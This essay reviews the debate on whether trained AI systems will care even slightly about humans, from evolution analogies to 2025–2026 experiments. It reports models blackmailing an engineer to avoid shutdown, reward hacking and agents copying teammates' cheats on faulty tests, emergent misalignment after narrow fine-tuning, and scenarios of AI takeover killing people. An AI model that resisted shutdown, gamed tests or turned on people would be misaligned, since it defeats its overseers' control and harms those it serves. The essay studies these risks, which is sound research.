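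This makes niceness different from wanting the world to contain good things. An agent that wanted as much pleasure as possible would have a reason to break up human bodies and use the material to produce pleasure more efficiently, just as the AI in Yudkowsky's well-known example would use it to make paperclips. If Carlsmith is right, an agent that gave up its concern for existing people in favour of better possible ones, as Habryka expected, would have lost its niceness rather than perfected it.

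Carlsmith thought people already have a rough practice of niceness in the liberal tradition of respecting boundaries. He imagined a community of humans who love paperclips. They obey the law, treat everyone well and fill their own backyards with paperclips, which is nobody else's business. Then they become richer and more numerous by fair means, until most of the future's resources go into paperclips, while everyone else keeps a large and secure backyard. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of loss from one group killing everyone else and taking their property.

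Christiano had made the same distinction, between losing control of the universe and dying. Respecting boundaries also helps with Soares's problem that a preference can be satisfied in many ways, because an AI that mostly leaves people alone doesn't have to decide which of their wishes to grant. One participant in the 2023 exchange had similarly suggested that, to a first approximation, pseudokindness means leaving people and their surroundings untouched.

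An AI would still have to decide where the boundaries are. If it did not think sunlight belonged to people, it could leave every person and all of the Earth's surface alone and still kill everyone by blocking the Sun. Carlsmith admitted that even humans have no settled view of what makes something one's own, and he did not claim that many other kinds of mind would arrive at the same ethic.

### A little sunlight

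Sunlight became the main example in September 2024, when Yudkowsky published *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was responding to "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Many of them argued that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that builds a shell around the Sun to collect its energy. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a hole in the shell.

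The size of the hole is easy to check. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6.4 million metres, on a sphere with a radius of 150 billion metres. The disc's area divided by the sphere's area is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky compared this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to pay. (Yudkowsky also rejected the separate idea that people could buy the light through trade.)

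He argued that an AI would want all the light because companies keep training their systems to solve harder problems, which rewards persistence. The chess program Stockfish, for example, fights for every pawn without any passion for chess. He also suggested that an AI with a hundred different goals would probably have at least one that it could always advance with a little more energy.

Commenters pointed out that some game-playing programs are less greedy. The Go program AlphaGo learned to maximise its chance of winning, not its margin, so it often gives away points once it is sure to win. Whether an AI takes everything therefore depends on its goals. But Yudkowsky's point about the hundred goals and Christiano's point about messy preferences each require only one preference of the right kind, so both could be correct about the same AI. It would then have one desire that nothing satisfies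 and another that is very slightly kind.

The outcome would depend on how much of its resources the AI had to give up to spare people. A billionth of the Sun's output would light Earth twice over. A trillionth is only about 1/450 of the light Earth now receives, so an AI that gave up exactly that much could not leave the planet as it is, but it could still keep people alive in some smaller shelter. Yudkowsky calculated that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone, and a trillionth of the Sun's output is several hundred times that. Christiano had made a similar distinction in 2023, when he said that at a billionth he did not think people had to die at all.

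Christiano's measure also relies on the assumption that an agent that cares slightly about people will give up a small share of its resources for them, which one later commenter called a fallacy. Suppose an AI could colonise a billion galaxies but must give up one to save Earth, and it values people's survival as much as a thousandth of a galaxy. If each additional galaxy is worth as much to it as the one before, it will let people die, however many galaxies it owns. It will save people only if the last few galaxies matter to it much less than the first.

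This is a good objection, but sparing Earth may mean giving up less than a galaxy. Another commenter estimated that an AI could begin its expansion with material from the Moon, Mercury and the asteroids, so sparing Earth would delay the expansion by only about a month. Christiano thought a month sounded roughly right. He agreed that an AI in a great hurry might not accept even that delay, and he had never claimed that a trace of kindness guaranteed survival.

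Several readers complained that Yudkowsky had not engaged with Christiano's argument. One added that Arnault was an odd example because he had given away tens of millions of dollars or more, so anyone who expected him to spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Others answered that he gave to causes he chose, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and had no reason to choose any particular stranger. Another reader thought even that comparison was unfair to humanity, which would only be asking to keep what it already had.

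Most of this criticism misses the essay's limited purpose. Yudkowsky was writing about superintelligences that do not care about people, and he said the whole argument depended on whether Arnault wanted to spend the $77. Christiano was arguing about whether an AI would want to. Yudkowsky stated in passing that nobody could use machine learning to make a superintelligence care, and left that for "a different and longer argument". The title gave readers a different impression because it left out that these superintelligences were indifferent. The original title was that superintelligences would not leave Earth a little sunlight. The LessWrong member who posted the essay there changed it after complaints, but the new title still left out the indifference.

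Yudkowsky and Soares answered Christiano's question more directly in the online supplement to their 2025 book, on the page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* Their answer was "Not in the way that matters." They accepted that AI systems might end up with slightly humanlike preferences in many ways, but thought most of those would not give humanity even a slightly nice future. They warned that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not 95 percent nice. This position is close to what Soares told Christiano in 2023 and easier to defend than a prediction of no kindness at all.

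In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt expected that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people but thought extinction unlikely. He doubted that the difference should affect what anyone does now. He thought someone who expects a takeover to kill 25 percent of people should usually work to prevent it in much the same way as someone who expects 90 percent.

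## What human evolution can show about trained AI

Christiano's hope for a trace of kindness relied partly on evidence from humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and so does much of Soares's pessimism. Participants in the debate use human evolution to argue that a trained mind's goals will differ from whatever its training selected for and that a mind's abilities can grow very suddenly. Soares and Yudkowsky also use it to explain why people are kind. Evolution could be good evidence for one of these three claims and poor evidence for the others.

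### Whether goals match the training target

In his 2022 post on people and genetic fitness, Soares described some imaginary offers. One would replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does the same job by calculation, steering you towards safe places with plenty of food. Soares would refuse, even if the module also made him attractive enough to make up for any mates it put off. In another offer, you die and something built from your atoms spreads your genes as efficiently as those atoms allow. A being that cared only about genetic fitness would consider this close to the best offer possible, but most people would be horrified.

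Soares argued that caring about one's children differs from caring about genetic fitness, though the two seem close, because parents would still love children who moved their minds onto computers and left their genes behind. He expected an AI's concern for goodness to diverge from actual goodness in a similar way once the AI had options its training never covered.

Almost everyone accepts that people don't pursue genetic fitness as such. Byrnes remarked in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that if they did, they would bid their life savings to become sperm donors. The dispute is over what this implies about AI.

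Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that human evolution shows very little about trained AI. He repeated a point from an earlier post, that modern people are not an example of a trained system meeting new conditions. The brain of a woman in London today learned from its own rewards and prediction errors in a world that already contained ice cream and contraceptives, not in prehistoric Africa. Pope called ancestral and modern humans different "training runs", in which similar brains learned from different experiences.

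Suppose developers train a program to recognise cats in photographs, and it fails to generalise to drawings of cats. If they instead train a fresh copy on drawings of dogs, it will behave differently from the first program, but that is because their training differed. Pope thought people wrongly treated the human case as a failure to generalise.

He also pointed out that the brain's reward system never mentions fitness. AI developers can at least try to reward what they actually want.

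Pope is right that growing up in a new environment differs from encountering it fully formed, but adults encounter new things too. A woman who was 30 when the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960 had grown up without it, and she could take it because it helped her get what she already wanted. Pope would say that her brain was still learning. An AI that keeps learning while in use would be in much the same position.

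In his October 2023 reply, Mowshowitz did not find Pope's distinction reassuring about the likely results of training AI. If each generation of humans is a new training run, he argued, its values depend heavily on its data and conditions. Developers will also train each new AI on new data with new methods.

In the comments on Cannell (2023), *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Byrnes wrote that everyone agrees a learner rewarded for something may fail to want it, and nearly everyone agrees it may come to want it. He said the dispute is over how likely such a learner is to fail catastrophically if nobody takes special precautions. Byrnes thought Soares would say about 90 percent for AGI. His own figure was perhaps 50 percent for the kind of AGI he expected, but he refused to give one for learners in general, and he did not think evolution was much help in choosing a figure.

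I think human evolution proves that selection can produce goals that don't match what was selected for. Men were selected for passing on their genes, yet most never try to donate to sperm banks. But evolution can't show that such a mismatch is 90 percent likely in trained AI.

### Cannell's case that evolution succeeded

Cannell thought Soares was criticising a detail of evolution's method and ignoring the result. Cannell estimated that humans have done more than 10,000 times better than a typical species of great ape. A commenter making the same argument under another post compared about 8 billion people with 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees. Cannell argued that if the human case is a guide to AI, it is an example of enormous success.

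He also argued that if intelligence commonly led species to stop reproducing, there should be traces of clever dinosaurs or elephants that built cities and died out, and he knew of none. But a commenter pointed out that intelligence may be rare, in which case few species have had the chance to die out this way.

Other commenters objected that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the size of the population. For example, a gene will spread if its carriers have 10 percent more surviving children than their neighbours. But once everybody carries it, everybody might have 20 percent fewer children than before it appeared, and the population would shrink. Cannell dismissed this as a technicality, arguing that humans have done well by any reasonable measure.

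One commenter who agreed that humans are very successful measured success by total body mass. Only cattle beat humans on that measure, and they do so because humans breed them for food. This suggests a better objection to Cannell, which is that a large population does not show that a creature's own aims match what selection favours.

Human population growth is better evidence than the growth in cattle numbers, because it happened largely through people wanting their children to live and learning how to keep them alive. But the link between those wishes and reproduction has weakened as people have gained more control over their lives. Many rich countries now have fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to keep a population stable.

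Cannell hoped for "some decoupling eventually", since the alternative was to keep multiplying forever. His opponent replied that this hope was already a departure from what evolution favours. Cannell answered that a predicted future failure is not evidence that failure is likely. That is fair, but by the same reasoning he cannot yet count human evolution as a finished success.

Byrnes added that human history so far fits many possible targets equally well, such as making copies of DNA molecules or making copies of anything that does the same job as DNA. If people moved their minds into computers, they would score zero on the first measure and perhaps very well on the second. Likewise, an AI could serve its makers well for years without sharing their aims, and its makers could not tell this from its behavior until its options changed.

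### The calculation behind sudden gains

Soares also used evolution as a precedent for a sudden jump in ability. Pope accepted that humans had made such a jump but thought it had a cause that AI training lacks. Most animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and their genes change only slightly from one generation to the next. Humans began to keep some of what they learned by passing it on through culture.

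Pope estimated that culture advances around 100,000 times faster than genes. He assumed that a brain makes two learning updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 631 million seconds. A person's brain therefore makes roughly 1.26 billion updates in the time natural selection takes one step. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the shared culture, the equivalent of about 126,000 updates survives.

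The length of a generation hardly matters, since 30 years instead of 20 would raise the result by only half. The other assumptions matter much more. Nobody knows how to count a brain's updates, and Pope offered no measurement of the share that culture preserves. He also treated one update as worth at least as much as a whole generation of selection, although selection tests an entire population. The result changes greatly with the last two assumptions:

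| Share of learning passed on | If an update is worth one generation of selection | If it is worth a thousandth of that |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 126,000 times faster | 126 times faster |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,260 times faster | 1.3 times faster |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.3 times faster | about 800 times slower |

Even if Pope's figure were 1,000 times too high, culture would still be much faster than genes. But the table also shows that the calculation cannot establish the size of the jump, which depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. The calculation also compares rates of learning, and a learner that keeps 100,000 times as much information would not necessarily be 100,000 times as capable.

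More importantly, Pope argued that AI training has no comparable reserve of wasted learning. Developers put most of their computing power into a single large model, rather than training millions of models for billions of steps each, deleting them all, and then making one small change to the design. Pope doubted that OpenAI had used as much computing power in total to tune GPT-4's design and training as it used for the final training run.

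Developers usually start each new model from scratch, which wastes the computing spent on earlier ones. Pope replied that new models use so much more computing that reusing the old work would not help greatly. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used a tenth, plus a hundredth, and so on, or about 11 percent as much as the newest. If each uses three times as much, the figure is 50 percent. In either case, the waste is far less than a factor of 100,000.

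Pope argued that a developer would have to do three foolish things to repeat the human jump in capability for the same reasons: build a learner whose own training signal left out human values, have it do billions of times more learning than the process that shaped it, and let it run unsupervised. He compared this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps. When its cars explode, the only thing other companies learn about car safety is not to use landmines.

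Later, a commenter on Pope's essay asked whether AI systems that reason at length about hard problems were beginning to meet these conditions. Another commenter replied that training can adjust a model based on the content of its reasoning, while evolution cannot write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps what it has learned about human values from one problem to the next, whereas each baby has to learn about them from the beginning.

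Pope thought progress could still be rapid, because AI systems might speed up AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. He expected either process to be less abrupt than the human jump, and thought researchers could study both in existing systems. His calculation therefore removes one reason to expect a sudden jump, but does not rule out one caused by these AI-specific processes.

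### What Mowshowitz and Kulveit disputed

Mowshowitz objected to Pope's conclusion that nobody should refer to evolution when forecasting AI. He asked readers to imagine that civilisation had developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, and that people consciously pursued genetic fitness. He argued that everyone would have found that history reassuring about AI, so the real history must be at least slightly worrying, because human history can't count as evidence only when it is reassuring.

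Mowshowitz replied to the landmine comparison that if the most successful car company in the world really did use landmines as hubcaps, people should trust car companies less. He is right that Pope's title claims too much. But Pope's explanation, if correct, makes the evidence from evolution much weaker, just as a bridge's collapse is less reason to worry about similar bridges if it turns out that someone blew it up.

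He also thought Pope's three conditions were stricter than necessary. In his view, a learner could be dangerous whether or not a developer created it deliberately. It would not need billions of times more learning behind it, as long as it was better at the things that matter, and supervision could fail even when present. These are strong objections to Pope's list, but they describe another way for things to go wrong, which needs its own evidence.

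Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, challenged this account of human evolution. Animals already pass on much that is not in their genes, for example when parents teach their young or beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys have "mirror neurons", which respond both when a monkey moves its hand and when it sees another do so. These make up about 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain. Kulveit found it odd that animals had not evolved to pass on more learning if doing so was so valuable.

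He suggested that something else may have changed first and made it worthwhile to learn more from others. It might have been fire, language, or culture itself, which tests and spreads ideas much as natural selection does genes. In his fantasy example, anyone who repeats a particular short string of symbols gains a 50 percent advantage in fitness. Our ancestors might have been easily able to pass on the string long before they found it. A discovery like that could produce a very sudden jump.

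A commenter replied that, without language, none of the channels animals use to pass on information can carry general knowledge about the world. The commenter argued that human progress took off when people began to pass on knowledge faster than it was lost through death. Kulveit answered that language is exactly the sort of invention that could appear suddenly and make many others possible.

The dates are hard to reconcile with Pope's simple version. Another commenter noted that *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago but began farming only about 12,000 years ago. The gap is about 14,400 generations of 20 years. At Pope's rate, culture would have made as much progress in that time as nearly 2 billion generations of natural selection, yet people were still hunting and gathering, and their tools had improved only gradually. Early culture must have preserved far less than Pope assumed,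 or something else that progress required was missing.

Population growth may partly explain how human progress accelerated without any further change in the brain. One commenter argued that technology advances roughly in proportion to the number of people, and that better technology then supports more people, so progress would be slow for a very long time and then accelerate. Kulveit's main point still holds. Pope's argument requires people to understand the human jump well enough to know that its cause is absent from AI, and the disagreement about dates suggests that they don't.

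### Byrnes's alternative to the usual analogy

Byrnes agreed with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training. He compared the human genome to the code that sets up a learning program, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. But he still thought human history gave reasons for concern, and explained why with a story about a demigod called Ev.

In one thought experiment, a designer named Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and a set of drives, such as a liking for sweet food and a dislike of injury. She tests the design in Africa, finds that it works, and leaves for 100,000 years. When she returns, people are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. She would not have predicted most of this,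 even though she designed every drive.

Pope's main objections do not apply to this story. Ev does not waste billions of steps of learning, and human brains stay essentially the same throughout. As Pope said, modern people learn from different experiences than the first humans did, but earlier humans created those experiences. An AI that worked on its own for a long time could change its circumstances in the same way, and later learn from conditions in which its developers never tested it.

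Byrnes also thought Pope had explained how people pass ideas on, but not how they select the good ones and keep building on them. Pope expected the need to gather new data to limit AI systems. Byrnes replied that good judgement can produce large gains without many new experiments, because some scientists learn far more than others from the same measurements, and badly analysed papers already contain much useful data.

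In January 2025, Byrnes thought publicly available AI systems could not yet do all of this to any significant degree, partly because they did not permanently revise what they knew as they worked. He expected the change to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. AI systems have since proved famous conjectures, so they can clearly produce and select new ideas in mathematics. A harder test is whether they can keep building on their own ideas in every field without people's help.

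The story has limits, which Byrnes mostly acknowledged. Ev left her creations alone, but developers can test an AI, look inside it and supervise it while it works. Byrnes thought supervision could make a large difference, though he doubted that people would stay closely involved. Ev also could not give humans an explicit desire for fitness, whereas developers may be able to give an AI an explicit desire to help people. One commenter added that AI systems learn from an enormous record of what humans value, which is far more detailed than a few drives for food and comfort.

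Another commenter argued that much of what evolution instilled in people has survived. People still avoid injury, for example, although the danger now comes from cars rather than lions. The commenter expected training to discourage killing people so strongly that an AI would also keep its aversion to killing. The comparison is encouraging only if the AI learns an aversion to people's deaths, and not just to causing them in ways its trainers would notice.

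Ev could also be surprised without being disappointed. Byrnes said it was pointless to ask whether she would be pleased with modern humans, because readers can give her whatever goal they like. The story supports the prediction that an AI with new powers will do things its developers did not foresee, but it gives no reason to expect those things to be unkind.

Byrnes's most relevant example for niceness was the virtual friend. People's social drives still lead them mainly to other people, because there are few convincing technological substitutes. He worried that charming artificial companions could change this. In the same way, even an AI that started with humanlike social drives might neglect people if it found something that satisfied those drives better.

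### Evolution as an explanation of kindness

Hardly anyone in the debate proposed making AI kind by repeating human evolution. Byrnes and the shard theory reviewer both said so in reply to Soares, and Yudkowsky thought rerunning something like Earth would be immoral. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of the supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against training AI systems in imitation hunter-gatherer tribes. They think even evolution would probably not produce human values again if it restarted from something like a jellyfish.

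This agreement makes Soares's first two propositions much less relevant. These were that kindness is only one way to earn trust, and that the details of human kindness depend on our ancestors' environment and brains. Both may be true, but they suggest only that repeating evolution would produce a different result, which is not an objection to a plan that doesn't repeat it.

An AI may be able to earn its rewards without caring about anyone. Kindness also has many parts, and a different learner may not acquire all of them from the same lessons. Human evolution adds little support to either claim, because it shows that human kindness had particular causes but not that other causes would fail to produce kindness.

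Yudkowsky and Soares make one argument from evolution that bears directly on training. The instructions for building a brain had to fit in a small genome, so natural selection favoured simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and the simplest way to produce that appearance was to make them actually good friends. Selection favoured real honesty for similar reasons, since the genome had no room for a complete guide to lying and people had to seem honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of separate conversational patterns in a network, so Yudkowsky and Soares think it has less need for such shortcuts.

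This argument is better than the general comparison with evolution because it identifies a difference that could affect the result. But a child's brain can store far more than a genome too, and most children still learn to care about others. The genome's small size limits the drives a child is born with, but not what she learns from them. The argument is therefore strongest if Byrnes is right that kindness depends on inborn drives. Gradient descent also has some bias toward simple solutions, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, and nobody has shown that this bias is too weak to favour real concern.

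Stressing the differences between gradient descent and natural selection also weakens the other evolutionary arguments made by people who think niceness is unnatural for AI. The more the two processes differ, the less we can infer about how often AI training will go wrong from the fact that human goals don't match genetic fitness. Humans still prove that such a mismatch is possible, but these people can't treat the two processes as alike when they discuss goals and as very different when they discuss kindness.

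People have already steered evolution towards friendliness by breeding dogs. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to the 2025 book, argues that breeding resembles AI training more than natural selection does, because breeders and developers both choose what to reward. Dogs have lower stress hormone levels than wolves and respond strongly to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The human brain, by contrast, comes with fixed rewards, and people can get some of them from cruelty.

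The essay acknowledges that a friendly dog would not necessarily make a good superintelligence, because it might replace its owners with more devoted ones. It also notes that developers who reward a model for pleasing its users can end up with one that encourages users' delusions. Breeders had another advantage that AI developers may lack. They could stop breeding from a dog that bit people, and no dog could work out what the breeders wanted and behave well only until it had puppies.

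## What trained models since 2022 show about lasting niceness

Comparisons with evolution and dog breeding matter less now that researchers can experiment on trained models. The positions in the debate imply different results. If Soares is right, a model's good behaviour should be a patchwork of habits that fails in unfamiliar situations. Pope expected good behaviour to survive each new way of making models more capable, as long as developers did some routine repair work. Byrnes expected reinforcement learning to dilute the kindness that models copy from human text. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested parts of all three predictions.

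### Whether alignment methods survived

In his April 2023 post, Pope listed eight alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, and eleven recent advances in capability, such as more efficient ways to spread training over many processors. He expected no serious conflict between any method and any advance. A new network design might require new settings for human-feedback training, but developers could find them with "ordinary" engineering. He made an exception for research on the inner workings of networks, since different designs probably have different internal parts.

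Pope applied the same reasoning to the two feedback loops he thought could still make AI progress rapid. He worried little about AIs doing AI research, because he thought a model's values come mostly from its data and hardly depend on its design. He called AIs refining their own training data "riskier", since training new models on the outputs of old ones could lead the new models away from human values, but he still thought developers could manage that risk.

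The best test so far came when AI systems began to work as agents, using software tools with little supervision, an advance that was not on Pope's list. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the data meant to teach good behaviour was almost entirely conversations, which had been enough for chatbots. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers put models from several companies into fictional workplace dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models, including Claude, blackmailed him.

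Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that such behaviour arose mainly because Claude's safety training didn't cover it, rather than because Anthropic's rewards had accidentally encouraged it. They think Claude treated the unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in science fiction often do. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

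The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations, which reduced bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent. In the most efficient dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gave them careful advice, without facing any temptation itself. This worked as well as a set of refusals 28 times larger.

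Pope's prediction held up well here. The old methods needed better data but remained useful, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the same tests of misbehaviour. But the repair was less routine than "ordinary" suggests. Anthropic had trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly on scenarios like those in the test. Its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, yet it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. A company that relied on the blackmail test alone would have thought it had solved the problem.

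Nor have the failures stopped. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

Pope's two feedback loops now exist on a small scale. Claude drafted the ethical advice in the new training data, then rewrote each answer after rereading it beside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. The rate of bad behaviour was about 1 percent with the rewriting and 19 percent without it. One pass through the loop that Pope considered riskier therefore made the model behave much better. However, people had written the constitution and checked the results with separate tests. Pope was more worried about many passes, with each model learning from the one before, and this experiment provides little evidence about their effects.

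Using AI agents to improve alignment training has a shorter record. In August 2026, Anthropic described agents that proposed training changes to correct ten alignment failures. The company called the results early positive signals, but it had not tested whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Models have become far more capable since 2022, and no single advance has made all the alignment methods fail at once. I think this counts somewhat against Soares's forecast of a sharp left turn. But he never named the thresholds he had in mind, so he can still say that no model has passed them.

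### Narrow training that makes a model bad

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) complicates Soares's prediction of patchy caring. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

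Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that it was not specific to insecure code. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They then asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical. When a user needed money quickly, the copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Copies trained on correct answers did not become malicious. Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on absurd ones.

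Reinforcement learning had the same effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers in a few subjects, and it became broadly misaligned. A reward is only a number and carries much less information than a written example, so they inferred that the training was probably drawing on something already in the model.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" uses a tool that separates a network's activity into about two million features, each of which tends to correspond to a recognisable pattern. Ten of these had the strongest control over the models' bad behaviour. The most powerful, which the paper calls the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model examined. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. Some of the reasoning models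 also wrote that they were playing a "bad boy".

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a sample of a million web documents for the kind of text that activates similar features in openly available models. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. To predict human writing, a model has to learn to write for cruel characters as well as kind ones, and further training on a few thousand bad answers about cars can apparently be enough to make it act like a cruel one.

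These results count against the idea that a model's good behaviour is only a collection of separate habits. If it were, training on bad advice about brakes should not have changed what the model said about bank robbery. Optimists can add that the misalignment was easy to reverse, since further training on about 200 harmless examples removed it from the model trained on insecure code.

A pessimist would find it alarming that a model's character can be changed and restored so easily. A man who has been kind for thirty years doesn't become a fraudster after a week of giving bad advice about cars, and if he did, nobody could turn him back in an afternoon. The experiments suggest that a model's character can affect almost everything it does and still be easy to change. They seem to weaken Soares's claim about patchiness, but not his doubt about whether the niceness would last.

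Pope's argument that a small part of a model's training data could not be very likely to ruin its alignment also needs qualifying. He reasoned that the internet contains every sort of text and alignment methods worked anyway. That may well be true of text scattered through pretraining, but emergent misalignment comes from bad data concentrated at the end of training, and Wang and colleagues found that the damage depended on the proportion of wrong answers in the mixture.

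The effect is also less universal than the first experiments made it seem. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 percent of the performance. But larger models were affected more severely, which is evidence against the hope that the problem will disappear as models improve.

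Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that fine-tuned models behaved worst on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73. They found no general "misalignment direction" that transferred between models, and they argue that a change of persona is a different phenomenon. If they are right, bad behaviour spreads from the training examples and weakens with distance, which is closer to Soares's patchwork.

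*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which separately trained models ended up with nearly the same direction, and argues that this direction exists before the bad training begins. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open, and I wouldn't rely much on the persona account until someone settles it.

### Narrow training that makes a model good

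The effects of a little good training might spread as widely as those of a little bad training can. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They wrote realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. In one type, the model had to admit uncertainty when overstating a scientific conclusion would have been easier. They mixed a small amount of this material into otherwise normal reinforcement learning, and compared the result with a model given the same amount of training without it.

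The model with the extra material did better on 44 of 53 other tests, including tests of deception, harmful advice and cheating. In a stricter experiment, the researchers used only conversations about health, and the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating. Good behaviour, like bad behaviour, had spread from one subject to others.

The model's good traits also lasted better under pressure. Instructions to play a harmful character had less effect on it, although it still followed instructions to be more helpful. The researchers then fine-tuned it on bad medical advice, the sort of data that causes emergent misalignment. Its medical answers got worse, but its other behaviour declined much less than a comparison model's. As Jagadeesh and colleagues point out, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the protection might have come from reinforcement learning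 in general and not from the good traits.

This is the most encouraging evidence for anyone who thinks that training can produce lasting niceness. Concern for human welfare was one of the trained traits, and it is close to what people in the debate mean by kindness. But the rewards depended on what the model wrote, so a model that had only become very good at expressing concern would have earned them too. The gains also appeared on tests with different tasks and graders. This shows that the model had learned something more general than how to please one grader, though it may not show what the model learned.

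What a model learns from good examples also depends on the documents it was trained on earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they should follow, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. This fits Soares's premise that the same lessons can affect different learners differently. It also gives developers a way to influence the outcome, which he did not expect them to find easily. OpenAI's experiment with "aligned" documents gives reason for caution, because the benefit almost disappeared once the tests were realistic.

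### What a model learns from cheating

Developers rarely train their models on bad advice, but they often reward cheating by mistake. A model that earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading is said to be reward hacking. For example, a programming agent might find out which answer a test expects and write code that prints that answer instead of computing it.

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in this way, on programming tasks like those used in real training, became misaligned in general. It even expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic later suggested that the model was learning what sort of character it was supposed to be. On this account, rewarding cheating made the model more like a malicious assistant, because a malicious assistant would cheat.

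The researchers prevented the wider misalignment by explicitly asking the model to cheat during training. The cheating and the rewards were the same with or without this request, which changed only what the cheating appeared to mean. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

This result supports both sides. Optimists can say that developers have found an easy way to prevent the damage, and that models draw conclusions about character much as people do. But the remedy does not stop the model from cheating, and developers have to know in advance where cheating may occur. The experiment also illustrates one of Soares's main points, that the rewarded behaviour does not determine what a learner concludes from it.

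The effect varies. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but the model had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

Good behaviour can also give way without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade getting around the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task as specified. An honest agent could hand in correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

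Working alone, 7 percent of agents cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams and let them read a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check had marked each program as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

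| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first column is high for gpt-5.6-luna, probably because of one sentence telling agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid included that sentence, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated, though none had seen anyone else do it. Without it, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated.

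Rejecting a cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, another AI system reviewed the work and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings worked better if they came early. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test before the system had accepted any cheat, 20 percent of its teammates cheated, compared with 82 percent when the same warning came after an acceptance.

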